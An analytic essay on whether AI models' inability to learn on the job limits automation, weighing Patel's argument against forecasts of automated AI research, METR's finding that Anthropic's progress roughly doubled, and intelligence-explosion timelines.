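In December 2025, Patel responded to an argument he had heard from people who expect rapid progress within five years. They defend the laborious training on checkable tasks as a way to build a superhuman AI researcher, and expect a million copies of this "automated Ilya", named after Sutskever, to then solve efficient learning from experience. Patel compares the plan to the old joke about a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He finds it "super implausible" that a researcher without the basic learning abilities of a child could find "the algorithm for AGI", which people have sought for most of a century.

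His doubt is partly that the problem is hard and partly that the AI doing the research would lack the ability it was looking for. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because people can design aircraft although they cannot fly. To find a better way of learning, a researcher has to propose designs, test them and recognise an improvement, so the objection depends on whether those activities need experience built up over months or years.

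Running many copies can also make up for a low success rate if the company can tell good ideas from bad ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy has one chance in 100,000 of producing a good idea. A million copies would produce about ten. A test that passes every good idea and wrongly passes one bad idea in 1,000 would leave the ten good ideas and about 1,000 bad ones. A second, independent test of the same quality would leave the ten good ideas and about one bad one. But each test takes computing time, and a method meant to produce benefits over six months of work is especially slow to test.

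Patel also doubts that training on checkable tasks will lead to such a researcher. He cites Toby Ord's estimate that the computing used for reinforcement learning would have to grow about a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. Ord had only a few public results to work from, all for OpenAI's early reasoning models.

A better case for the limit is that research takes judgement. An experienced researcher has watched many ideas fail, mostly in ways nobody published, and drops similar ideas before spending money on them. After a year at one laboratory, she knows which of its measurements are noisy and why last spring's attempt at a similar experiment failed. In Becker's terms, the sense of which ideas tend to fail is general skill, which a developer might train into a model. Knowledge of last spring's attempt is firm-specific, and a model can get it only from records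 or from having worked at the laboratory at the time.

### Full automation and partial automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that once AI can "entirely" automate a researcher's job, it will also be feasible to automate most other jobs. If they are right, a limit that keeps AI from automating most other jobs would also keep it from fully automating research.

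A company that automated 90% of its research and kept people for the remaining 10% would not meet the "entirely" in Erdil and Barnett's condition, but its research might still go several times faster. They also do not mention learning on the job among the abilities that researchers need, listing instead agency, work with images and other media, and coherence over long contexts.

Their main evidence concerns laboratory science. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, a survey of occupations, and judged that a system could do six of them by abstract reasoning alone. The six included only one of the five most important tasks, because the others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way and found that much of the work was physical or required advanced agency. AI researchers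 don't do this kind of laboratory work, so the evidence applies to them only through the need to coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project on course, which most office jobs share.

Erdil and Barnett also raise an objection that would apply even to a model that learned perfectly. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If ideas and experiments cannot easily replace each other, a flood of automated researchers would soon be waiting for results. A standard formula from economics shows the effect. With equal weight on research effort L and experiments K, the output of research is

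Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If σ were also 0.7 in AI research, and the stock of chips stayed the same, more effort would have these results:

| Research effort | Output of research |
|---|---|
| 1 (today) | 1 |
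| 8 times as much | 2.3 times |
| 12 times as much | 2.5 times |
| 100 times as much | 3.7 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times |

The ceiling would be five times today's pace. If σ were 1, there would be no ceiling, and 100 times the effort would produce ten times the output. Erdil and Barnett accept that nobody has a good estimate for AI research, so the table illustrates their argument and is not a forecast.

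### What a laboratory can do that a small firm cannot

Patel's own account of which work suits AI gives a reason to expect AI research to be an exception to this limit. Much AI research is verifiable and grindable, his two conditions for fast progress, and it consists largely of text and code. For example, a thousand agents can each try to make the same small model train faster, starting from identical weights, and a test score shows which succeeded.

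Other parts of AI research would be hard for a model to learn. A company can afford only a few of its largest training runs, and it cannot repeat one with a single decision changed. Small experiments cannot fully replace these runs, because a change that helps a small model sometimes fails in a large one. Choosing what goes into a large run is therefore like Patel's court cases, with few attempts and late results. People have few examples to learn from as well, since a researcher who sees four large runs a year for five years sees only 20.

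The laboratory also owns the data. Lessons about Anthropic's own code are as specific as lessons about a single video channel, but every copy of Claude that works on that code could use them, so they are more likely to be worth the cost of training.

The company can also put the lessons into the weights fairly often. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September and a third in September or October. Each could in principle have learned from records of its predecessors' work, including their failed experiments. A lesson from June might then reach the weights by autumn, and the models could rely on notes until then. Each model's weights would still be frozen while it was in use, but for the firm this would be closer to learning every two months than to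 not learning at all.

Such records may be less useful than their volume suggests. Patel expects returns from pooled experience to diminish, since the first thousand copies of an AI consultant would each learn a great deal and the next thousand much less. Thousands of agents working on one codebase would keep meeting the same problems. The weak gains in the programming series of *Continual Learning Bench* also count against the optimistic view, although the systems tested could not learn through weight updates.

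Greenblatt thinks that developers will probably automate AI research fully before their models match the best people at learning on the job. Developers would compensate for poor sample efficiency by building many practice environments, using huge amounts of computing where feedback is scarce and sharing each lesson among all copies of a model. If a model needed 1,000 attempts to learn what a good researcher learns from one, 5,000 copies each making one useful attempt a day would together learn five such lessons a day. This works only if the attempts are similar enough to teach the same lesson, which is more likely for debugging than for choosing a research direction.

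### How automated coders could bring continual learning sooner

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with several colleagues, uses this possibility to answer Patel. In a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay, he agreed with most of it and named continual learning as their only serious disagreement. He expects developers first to build a "superhuman coder", a system that programs better than people. It would speed up the search for better algorithms, leading to full automation of AI research and even faster progress. An innovation that seemed likely to come in 2032, Patel's date for learning on the job, might then arrive within a year of the coder.

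The first step does not assume what Patel denies, because programming is the work where he concedes that models do well. How much it speeds up research depends on how much of research is programming. If programming takes up a share s of the work and automation makes it k times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose automated coders work 20 times as fast as people. If programming is half of research, research as a whole goes 1.9 times as fast, and a discovery that would have taken four years takes just over two. If programming is 90% of research, research goes 6.9 times as fast, and the same discovery takes seven months. Kokotajlo's timing therefore depends on either programming being a very high share of research or a second step in which AI takes over the rest of the work too. Patel's objection about judgement applies to that second step.

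*AI 2027* describes a less dramatic route, in which the leading company adds another round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with more and more of the data coming from real work. Kokotajlo calls the early version "janky", and in the scenario more elegant methods replace it a few months later. On this route, automated researchers would have a much easier task than Patel's joke implies. They would have to make existing methods of fine-tuning cheaper, more frequent and less prone to forgetting, rather than discover the algorithm for AGI in one leap. Each of those improvements is a measurable engineering problem.

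Patel, like Kokotajlo, expects gradual progress on continual learning rather than a single breakthrough. He compares it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated and developers are still improving. In December 2025 he predicted that a company would release something called continual learning within a year, but that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. He and Kokotajlo disagree on whether automated coders will speed up this progress much.

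### The research job, task by task

A researcher's work consists of several tasks, and they depend on lasting experience to different degrees. The division below is a rough one.

| Task | What can replace experience | What experience still adds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and fixing code | The codebase, its tests and comments | Reasons that nobody wrote down |
| Running experiments | Logs and written procedures | Knowing which odd readings matter |
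| Studying earlier work | Papers and internal reports | Knowledge of unrecorded failures |
| Proposing ideas | Broad training and many cheap trials | A sense of which directions are exhausted |
| Choosing what to scale up | Small trial runs | A sense of which small results will hold |
| Interpreting results | Repeat runs and independent tests | Suspicion of results that look too good |
| Setting priorities | Written plans | Knowing the company and its people |

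Programming, running experiments and studying earlier work depend least on lasting experience, provided colleagues write things down. Setting priorities and choosing what to scale up depend on it most. Proposing ideas and interpreting results fall in between, because most of the skill is general.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos Preview on these middle tasks before its release. According to *METR*, a web page summarising the test, the model worked on a machine learning problem with an unpublished solution. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 found two. METR estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to think of, build and test these insights. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

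Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both had frozen weights, so the improvement from two insights to four came from better training before release. Too little time in the job does not explain the remaining faults either, since the comparison was with an engineer who would finish within a week. A careful graduate student checks a surprising result even on her first day at a laboratory. Only judging ideas might depend on long experience, and that would be experience of the field more than of one employer.

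### What the companies measure

AI companies published several figures during 2026 on how much of their research their models do, and the figures for coding are the highest. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic cautions in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Anthropic describes reaching this point in stages, from engineers copying short snippets out of chatbots to agents writing and editing whole files.

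Programming is only part of research, so Anthropic also keeps an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might rate Claude's work generously. The index also does not account for the importance of the work, so it could rise quickly while people kept making the most important decisions. Even so, such a rise with models that did not learn while in use is hard to reconcile with the idea that the inability to learn on the job blocks most research work.

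OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

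The intervention figure's bearing on Patel's argument depends on why supervisors stepped in. If they kept explaining the same local convention in every new session, the models failed to retain lessons that an employee would have kept. If they corrected a new misunderstanding each time, the models were unreliable. Supervisors might also have stepped in because the instructions were incomplete, which would happen with a human intern too.

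In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam finds no acceleration in OpenAI's results on real research tasks, which he reads as flat. Benchmark scores rose over the same period. One would expect this pattern if models got better at tasks with clear instructions but made less progress on the messier work around them.

The most demanding check came from outside the companies. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results they judged. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

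Researchers know the subject of their own paper better than almost anyone, and they might judge a stranger's attempt harshly whether a person or a model made it. There were also only two cases. Still, the pattern matches the task table, since the agents managed to write the code without any experience of the project but fell short on research that experts would accept.

### Twice the pace at Anthropic

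METR also estimated the effect of AI on a whole company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks until late October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and METR took no payment.

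Mowshowitz quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise it. This estimate rests largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup, and attributes most of the speedup to AI.

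Bot Mutiny lists reasons for caution. METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration is very uncertain. Other reasonable analysis choices give rates between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

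METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could speed up other developers. Outside readers therefore cannot check the strongest part of the case, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

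Anthropic's staff believe the gains are much larger. According to The Indian Express, those who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys. In the 2025 trial that Patel cited, developers felt faster with AI but were actually slower.

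Large personal gains and a doubled pace could still both be real. In the formula above, 12 times the research effort gives 2.5 times the output, and eight times the effort gives 2.3 times. If that is roughly what happened, scarce experiments explain why the company's gains are smaller than the ones staff perceive, and the difference is not evidence that a lack of continual learning is holding AI back. METR, however, saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing, experiments or data. It was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it got more information.

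The acceleration has come mostly from AI assisting people, and METR saw only signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. This limits what the evidence shows, because an assistant can rely on its user to remember earlier failed attempts. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Summarising one of them, he wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though development could by default accelerate further.

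The speed-up also surprised people who had expected AI to help. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders could easily miss the speed-up because much of it comes from unreleased models. On released models, the rate looks almost unchanged apart from a jump at Mythos.

### Anthropic's threshold and its prospectus

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for automated research, which the company had to describe to investors in its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that prospectus. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had determined the threshold was met.

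The policy allows two ways of meeting it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model does not seem close to this. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two did before. AI's contribution to research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed up progress further.

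Anthropic based its determination on the second route, and on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It does not think Mythos 5.2 has crossed the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. The filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. It therefore shows what the company believes about its own research but gives outsiders little evidence to weigh.

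Anthropic's earlier measurements were close to the threshold. In August it reported an acceleration factor of less than two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the unredacted figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

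The prospectus is also meant to raise money. Anthropic and its existing shareholders hope to raise up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version as presenting recursive self-improvement as the core business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. A company with that plan gains from appearing close to recursive self-improvement. It also has a legal reason to disclose every serious risk early, so the wording does not show clearly which motive explains it.

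### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A doubled pace would matter much more if it kept increasing. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR about a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could keep research accelerating by itself. A simplified case shows what this feedback depends on.

Suppose that AI does all the research, the stock of chips stays the same, and the latest doubling of software efficiency took 12 months. The company can now run twice as many automated researchers, but ideas get harder to find, so the next doubling needs more effort. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much effort as the last, the next one takes nine months and the one after just under seven. In theory, infinitely many doublings would finish within four years of the start of the 12-month one. If each doubling instead needs 2.5 times as much effort as the last,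 the next one takes 15 months and progress slows down.

Erdil and Barnett estimate that, if researchers' effort were the only input, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI research would be about as likely as not. They think limits on experiments make it unlikely in practice. An inability to learn on the job would weaken the acceleration in a similar way. If people still had to choose what to scale up, doubling the number of automated researchers would not double the research effort, because their proposals would have to wait for people's decisions.

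### What kind of failure remains

Of the failures in the 2026 record, overconfidence and weak testing seem least likely to come from an inability to learn on the job, since a new hire can avoid both. They look like the unreliability that Greenblatt and Narayanan describe in other work, which better training has been reducing. The supervisors' interventions at OpenAI could reflect either problem.

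The failure that best fits Patel's argument is poor judgement about which ideas and results matter, which appears in both METR's test of Mythos Preview and the rejected papers. Researchers build this judgement over years. But we can't tell from the rejected papers whether the agents lacked experience of the project, general research skill or enough attempts. To separate these explanations, someone could give the same agents a series of projects at one laboratory, with and without the record of earlier projects, and have the same experts mark every result. If the record raised the marks substantially, learning had been the obstacle and notes could partly overcome it. If the marks stayed low in both conditions, the agents would need better training or a kind of learning that notes do not provide.

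The acceleration at Anthropic may also help less with continual learning than with other problems, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. An automated researcher can raise a model's score on a mathematics benchmark because the score arrives within hours. It takes longer to find out whether a new method makes a model a better colleague after six months, and that improvement is harder to define. Tests such as Continual Learning Bench and Epoch AI's board game reduce this difficulty by giving learning a score that an agent can try to raise overnight. But their tasks are far shorter than a job, so an agent could raise the score without solving the problem that Patel describes.

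## Whose timeline does the argument favour?

Patel used his argument to justify expecting slower progress than many of his podcast guests did. Several people who accept most of the argument gave earlier dates than he did, because they expected automated researchers to find the missing method. Patel came to share their view in November 2026.

### The dates people gave in 2025

In June 2025 Patel put even odds on an AI being able, by 2028, to do his small business's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and submit the form. He put the same odds on an AI that learns on the job as a person does, in any white-collar work, by 2032.

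Patel based the tax date on an analogy. He thought computer use was at the stage of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and developers had taken four years to get from there to GPT-4. He had less evidence for his estimate on learning. He pointed out that GPT-1 was seven years old, so another seven years might bring a method he could not yet picture.

Douglas and Bricken had told Patel that an agent would handle this kind of tax work by the end of 2026. He doubted it, partly because even simple ideas take a long time to get working. By his count, two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the training method behind such models looks simple in hindsight.

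Kokotajlo replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that he and Patel were not far apart. He treated the tax milestone as roughly equivalent to his "superhuman coder", which he expected in early 2028. They disagreed about what would follow. Kokotajlo put the chance of flexible learning arriving by the end of 2028 at 50%, four years before Patel's date, because he expected superhuman coders to speed up the search for it. Greenblatt's median for events going "crazy" was roughly 2032, the same year as Patel's date, though he and Patel disagreed about whether learning was the main obstacle.

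Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* has the explosion happening a year before his own median. He told a reader that his median had already moved to 2028 when he published it, because his improved forecasting model gave later dates and AI agents were not quite as good as he had expected. METR's measurements also moved his estimate slightly later, because a simple exponential extrapolation of them was plausible.

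The range of forecasts widened over the winter. Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, Transformer reported. Karpathy thought the field was three to five big papers away from one, which is compatible with his expectation that useful AI employees would take a decade. Patel wrote in December that human-level continual learning might need another five to ten years. In February, Amodei gave a 90% chance of his "country of geniuses" within ten years, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. His forecast doesn't depend on continual learning, since he doubts it is necessary.

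| Made | Forecaster | Event | Odds and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Douglas and Bricken | Reliable computer-use agents that can do a person's taxes | Expected by the end of 2026 |
| June 2025 | Patel | AI does his business's taxes "end-to-end" | 50% by 2028 |
| June 2025 | Patel | AI learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" | 50% by 2032 |
| June 2025 | Kokotajlo | "flexible online learning" | 50% by the end of 2028 |
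| June 2025 | Greenblatt | "things going crazy" | Median of roughly 2032 |
| December 2025 | Patel | Companies release something "which they call continual learning" | "Probably" in 2026 |
| December 2025 | Patel | "human level continual learning" | Perhaps "another 5 to 10 years" |
| By January 2026 | Douglas | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| February 2026 | Amodei | A "country of geniuses in a data center" | 90% within ten years |

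### Forecasts that fall due in 2026

Both of Douglas's forecasts were for the end of 2026, and both look too early, though the verdict on continual learning depends on what counts as a satisfying solution. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a conversation published on 24 November, Patel (2026) still said that the models lack basic learning abilities. The best systems on *Continual Learning Bench* achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement. In Douglas's favour, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in Epoch AI's board game after practice, but it relied on notes and its weights were frozen, so the forecast is correct only if notes count as a solution.

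The tax forecast was probably wrong too. In June 2026 Patel still found that models were improving much more slowly at computer use than at programming. In March the best system completed only about 4% of the freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. Stronger models came out in the autumn, so a late success is possible.

Patel's prediction about a release is harder to score, because it requires only that a company call a product continual learning. In August 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he was still writing about what would change "once we have continual learning", and nothing released by then had satisfied him. His forecast of AI companies' revenue by 2030 already looks too cautious, given how fast revenue grew in 2026.

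Forecasts have also underestimated the speed of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, well above what Greenblatt had predicted for the year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as saying that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress.

So far, forecasters have overestimated AI's progress in learning on the job and underestimated its progress in research. We would expect this if Patel were right that such learning is hard and Kokotajlo were right that AI research can speed up without it. But the sample is small, Douglas made both early forecasts, and METR measured progress on well-specified tasks.

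### Patel moves to 2030

By the summer of 2026 Patel had changed his reasons for doubting a rapid explosion. In August he debated Greenblatt in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* and argued mainly that AI progress depends on data from human experts. He did not see how a model could learn to run a company or get a bill through Congress without such data. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Mowshowitz noted with pleasure that Patel never said "continual learning" in the debate.

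Greenblatt thought developers could train models to learn quickly by building a wide variety of practice environments. In each one, a model would have to work out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources, and its mistakes would set it back. A model trained this way could then start at a chipmaker such as TSMC and learn the job there, through something like a scaled-up version of in-context learning.

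He offered a rough comparison as a sign that this is already happening. He said that in an hour a current model understands a large codebase about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, might have matched a single day of a person's experience. If "a few weeks" means 15 working days, the equivalent experience doubled almost four times in about 18 months. At that rate it would reach six months of work, Patel's usual test, in the autumn of 2027, and two years in the summer of 2028. The calculation extrapolates far from two impressions, and it covers only codebases, where most of what a newcomer needs is in the files.

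Greenblatt expected AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031, and to beat all people on the job in about 2033. Greenblatt thought AI would replace Patel's video editor between those dates, at roughly the same time as it automated research, depending on how much effort developers put into AI's understanding of video.

He also said that if he saw research fully automated, he would expect the rest within about a year. This can be consistent with the gap of two or three years between his dates, because the difference between two medians can be larger than the typical delay. Suppose there are five equally likely futures, in which AI automates research in 2028, 2029, 2031, 2034 or 2040, and beats everyone at every job one, one, two, one or one years later, respectively. The median dates are then 2031 and 2033, while the typical delay is one year.

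Three months after the debate, Patel gave up the slow view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, at least most of a decade away. He now expected it by 2030 and thought it plausible in 2027. He believed AI would match the best human researchers within a couple of years at most, and that this would compress a great deal of progress into a single year. He had watched models advance quickly in mathematics, where a checker can verify the answer, and he cited METR's findings at Anthropic.

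Patel did not retract his account of ordinary jobs. When a reader objected that AI was not transforming their own work, he answered that he had spent a year and a half arguing that missing learning abilities make models less productive. He still called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He kept the first three premises of his argument and dropped the fourth, that no remedy would arrive within a few years. He dropped it because he came to expect automated researchers, not because he had seen a model that learns on the job.

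Others moved in the same direction after METR's report. thezvi reported in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline had returned to an intelligence explosion in 2027, the date in his scenario. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that the difference was not huge and that either probability would justify serious planning.

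| Made | Forecaster | Event | Odds and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Greenblatt | AI fully automates AI research | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| August 2026 | Greenblatt | AI "beats all humans on the job" | Median of about 2033 |
| November 2026 | Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, "plausibly as early as next year" |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | An explosion gives AI more competent than any expert | Over 50% before 2029, expected in 2027 |
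| November 2026 | Erdil | The same event | About 20% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| November 2026 | Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year, without a slowdown |

Mowshowitz warned that some people would treat a quiet 2027 as proof that everyone in the lower half of this table had been wrong. He compared those in the lower half to the election forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were almost certain he would lose. Silver would have deserved to lose only a little credibility if Hillary Clinton had won.

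A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If superintelligence does not arrive within a year, Christiano's one in three scores 0.11, and a sceptic who said 1% scores almost zero. If it does arrive, Christiano scores 0.44 and the sceptic 0.98. A year without superintelligence should therefore move opinion slightly towards the sceptic, but a single year's outcome is weak evidence of whether one in three was a reasonable estimate.

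### Why the odds might fall after 2030

Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 is consistent with his median of 2040 if the yearly chance falls. Twenty per cent over 2027 and 2028 is about 11% a year. For the total to reach 50% only in 2040, the chance after 2028 has to average about 4% a year. These rates are approximate because the two figures describe slightly different events.

Patel described the same shape in June 2025. The computing used to train leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year. He argued that this growth cannot continue beyond this decade, because chips and electric power will run short and the cost will take up too much of the economy. Later progress will have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers will already have made the easy improvements. If progress came later than the dates he gave even odds, he thought the world might look fairly normal into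 the 2030s or even the 2040s.

The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this kind of reasoning in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. According to readers' summaries on Astral Codex Ten, he argues that AI companies are content to scale up today's methods while those methods keep working. If the gains ran out, the companies would all look for a new approach at the same time, and would find one if it existed. One reader thought continual learning would also become a much more attractive target in that case. Another replied that companies are already working hard on every available approach, which would leave less effort in reserve than Alexander supposes.

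Patel's reason for expecting a slowdown also depends on people doing the research. If AI takes over much of that work before 2030, the search for better algorithms may not slow down when the growth in chips does. The timeline therefore depends on whether AI can automate its own development before it can learn on the job.

### Two cases and one sum

A small model shows how much depends on this. In one case, AI can automate AI research without continual learning, so an intelligence explosion can begin soon after automated coding. In the other case, AI research itself needs continual learning, so the explosion has to wait until people have developed it. The chance of an explosion by the end of 2028 is then

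P = qA + (1 − q)B

Here q is the chance that research can do without continual learning, A is the chance of an explosion by the end of 2028 if it can, and B is the chance if it cannot. Suppose that q is 50%, A is 50% and B is 20%. These are illustrative numbers and not anybody's forecast. They give

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

or 35%. The next table keeps B at 20% and varies the other two.

| Chance that research can do without continual learning (q) | A = 20% | A = 50% | A = 80% |
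|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 26% | 32% |
| 50% | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 44% | 68% |

In the column where A is 20%, Patel's argument makes no difference, because if automated coding is no nearer than continual learning, it does not matter which of them research has to wait for. Where A is 80%, changing one's mind about the argument moves the answer by 36 percentage points. The argument therefore matters most to people who expect automated coding soon, a much more common expectation by autumn 2026 than when Patel first wrote.

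The model also shows that a forecaster's headline figure is a poor guide to their view of Patel's argument. Someone who is sure that research can do without continual learning, and who gives automated coding a 20% chance of arriving in time, ends up at 20%. So does someone who gives automated coding a 50% chance, thinks research has a 40% chance of doing without continual learning, and sees no chance of continual learning by 2028.

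The two cases are too simple, because partly automated research could bring continual learning sooner even if people still made the main decisions. In December 2025, Patel estimated that continual learning would take another five to ten years, which means it would arrive between the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. By the end of 2026, four to nine years of work at the old pace would remain. If researchers then worked twice as fast, they would finish between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2031. At four times the old pace, they would finish between the end of 2027 and the spring of 2029.

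Doubling the pace is thus enough to move the early end of Patel's range to the date Kokotajlo gave in June 2025. But METR found its doubling at a single company, on well-specified tasks, and nobody has measured whether work on continual learning has accelerated. If it has not, Patel's original dates still apply in the case where research depends on learning.

### An explosion inside a laboratory

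If research doesn't need continual learning, the fast change happens first inside AI companies. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that his median expectation was four or five years of AI progress in one year once AI matches the best human researchers. He compared five years of progress to the distance between GPT-3 and Claude Mythos 5. thezvi's account of the Christiano interview mentions the possibility of ten years of progress in one year.

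Most of the gain would have to come from better algorithms, because a company could not multiply its chips a thousandfold within a year. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos was trained with a little over 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3. He thought a model trained today with GPT-3's compute would be somewhat better than GPT-4 and about as good as the best model of three years ago. From these figures, he estimated that making five years of overall progress without the extra compute would take around eight years' worth of algorithmic progress.

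Patel asked whether such a model could do things that nobody can turn into a practice exercise, such as negotiating a trade deal. Greenblatt expected much of the skill to carry over. He added that any shortfall might not matter much at first, because AI that was extremely good at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world even if it were poor at politics. Patel compared this to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how Parliament worked.

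In this version, human-level learning on the job might come late in the sequence or hardly affect its speed. Office workers would see little change until the new systems were released, and then a lot of change at once.

AI systems could also become able to learn on the job abruptly because, as Greenblatt pointed out, the largest training runs use far more computation than a person does in a lifetime. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about one lifetime's worth, 3 × 10²³ operations, and GPT-3 could not have done an office job. A run of 10²⁷ operations would equal more than 3,000 lifetimes. If someone discovered how to get as much out of each operation as a person does, an AI company could turn a weak learner into a very strong one without waiting for new hardware.

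Only the method would be missing, and the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to find. The comparison also depends on an uncertain estimate of what the brain does.

### An explosion spread across many jobs

If research does need continual learning, rapid change may begin in ordinary workplaces, as in the broadly deployed intelligence explosion that Patel described in June 2025. He expected the value of AI to rise sharply once models could learn on the job. He thought a system that pooled what all its copies learned might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even without further advances in algorithms.

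Patel's December essay describes how the merging might work, following a suggestion by Millidge. Specialised agents would each combine a small general core with the skills for one job. They would do the work and send what they learned back to a central model, which would train on it in batches.

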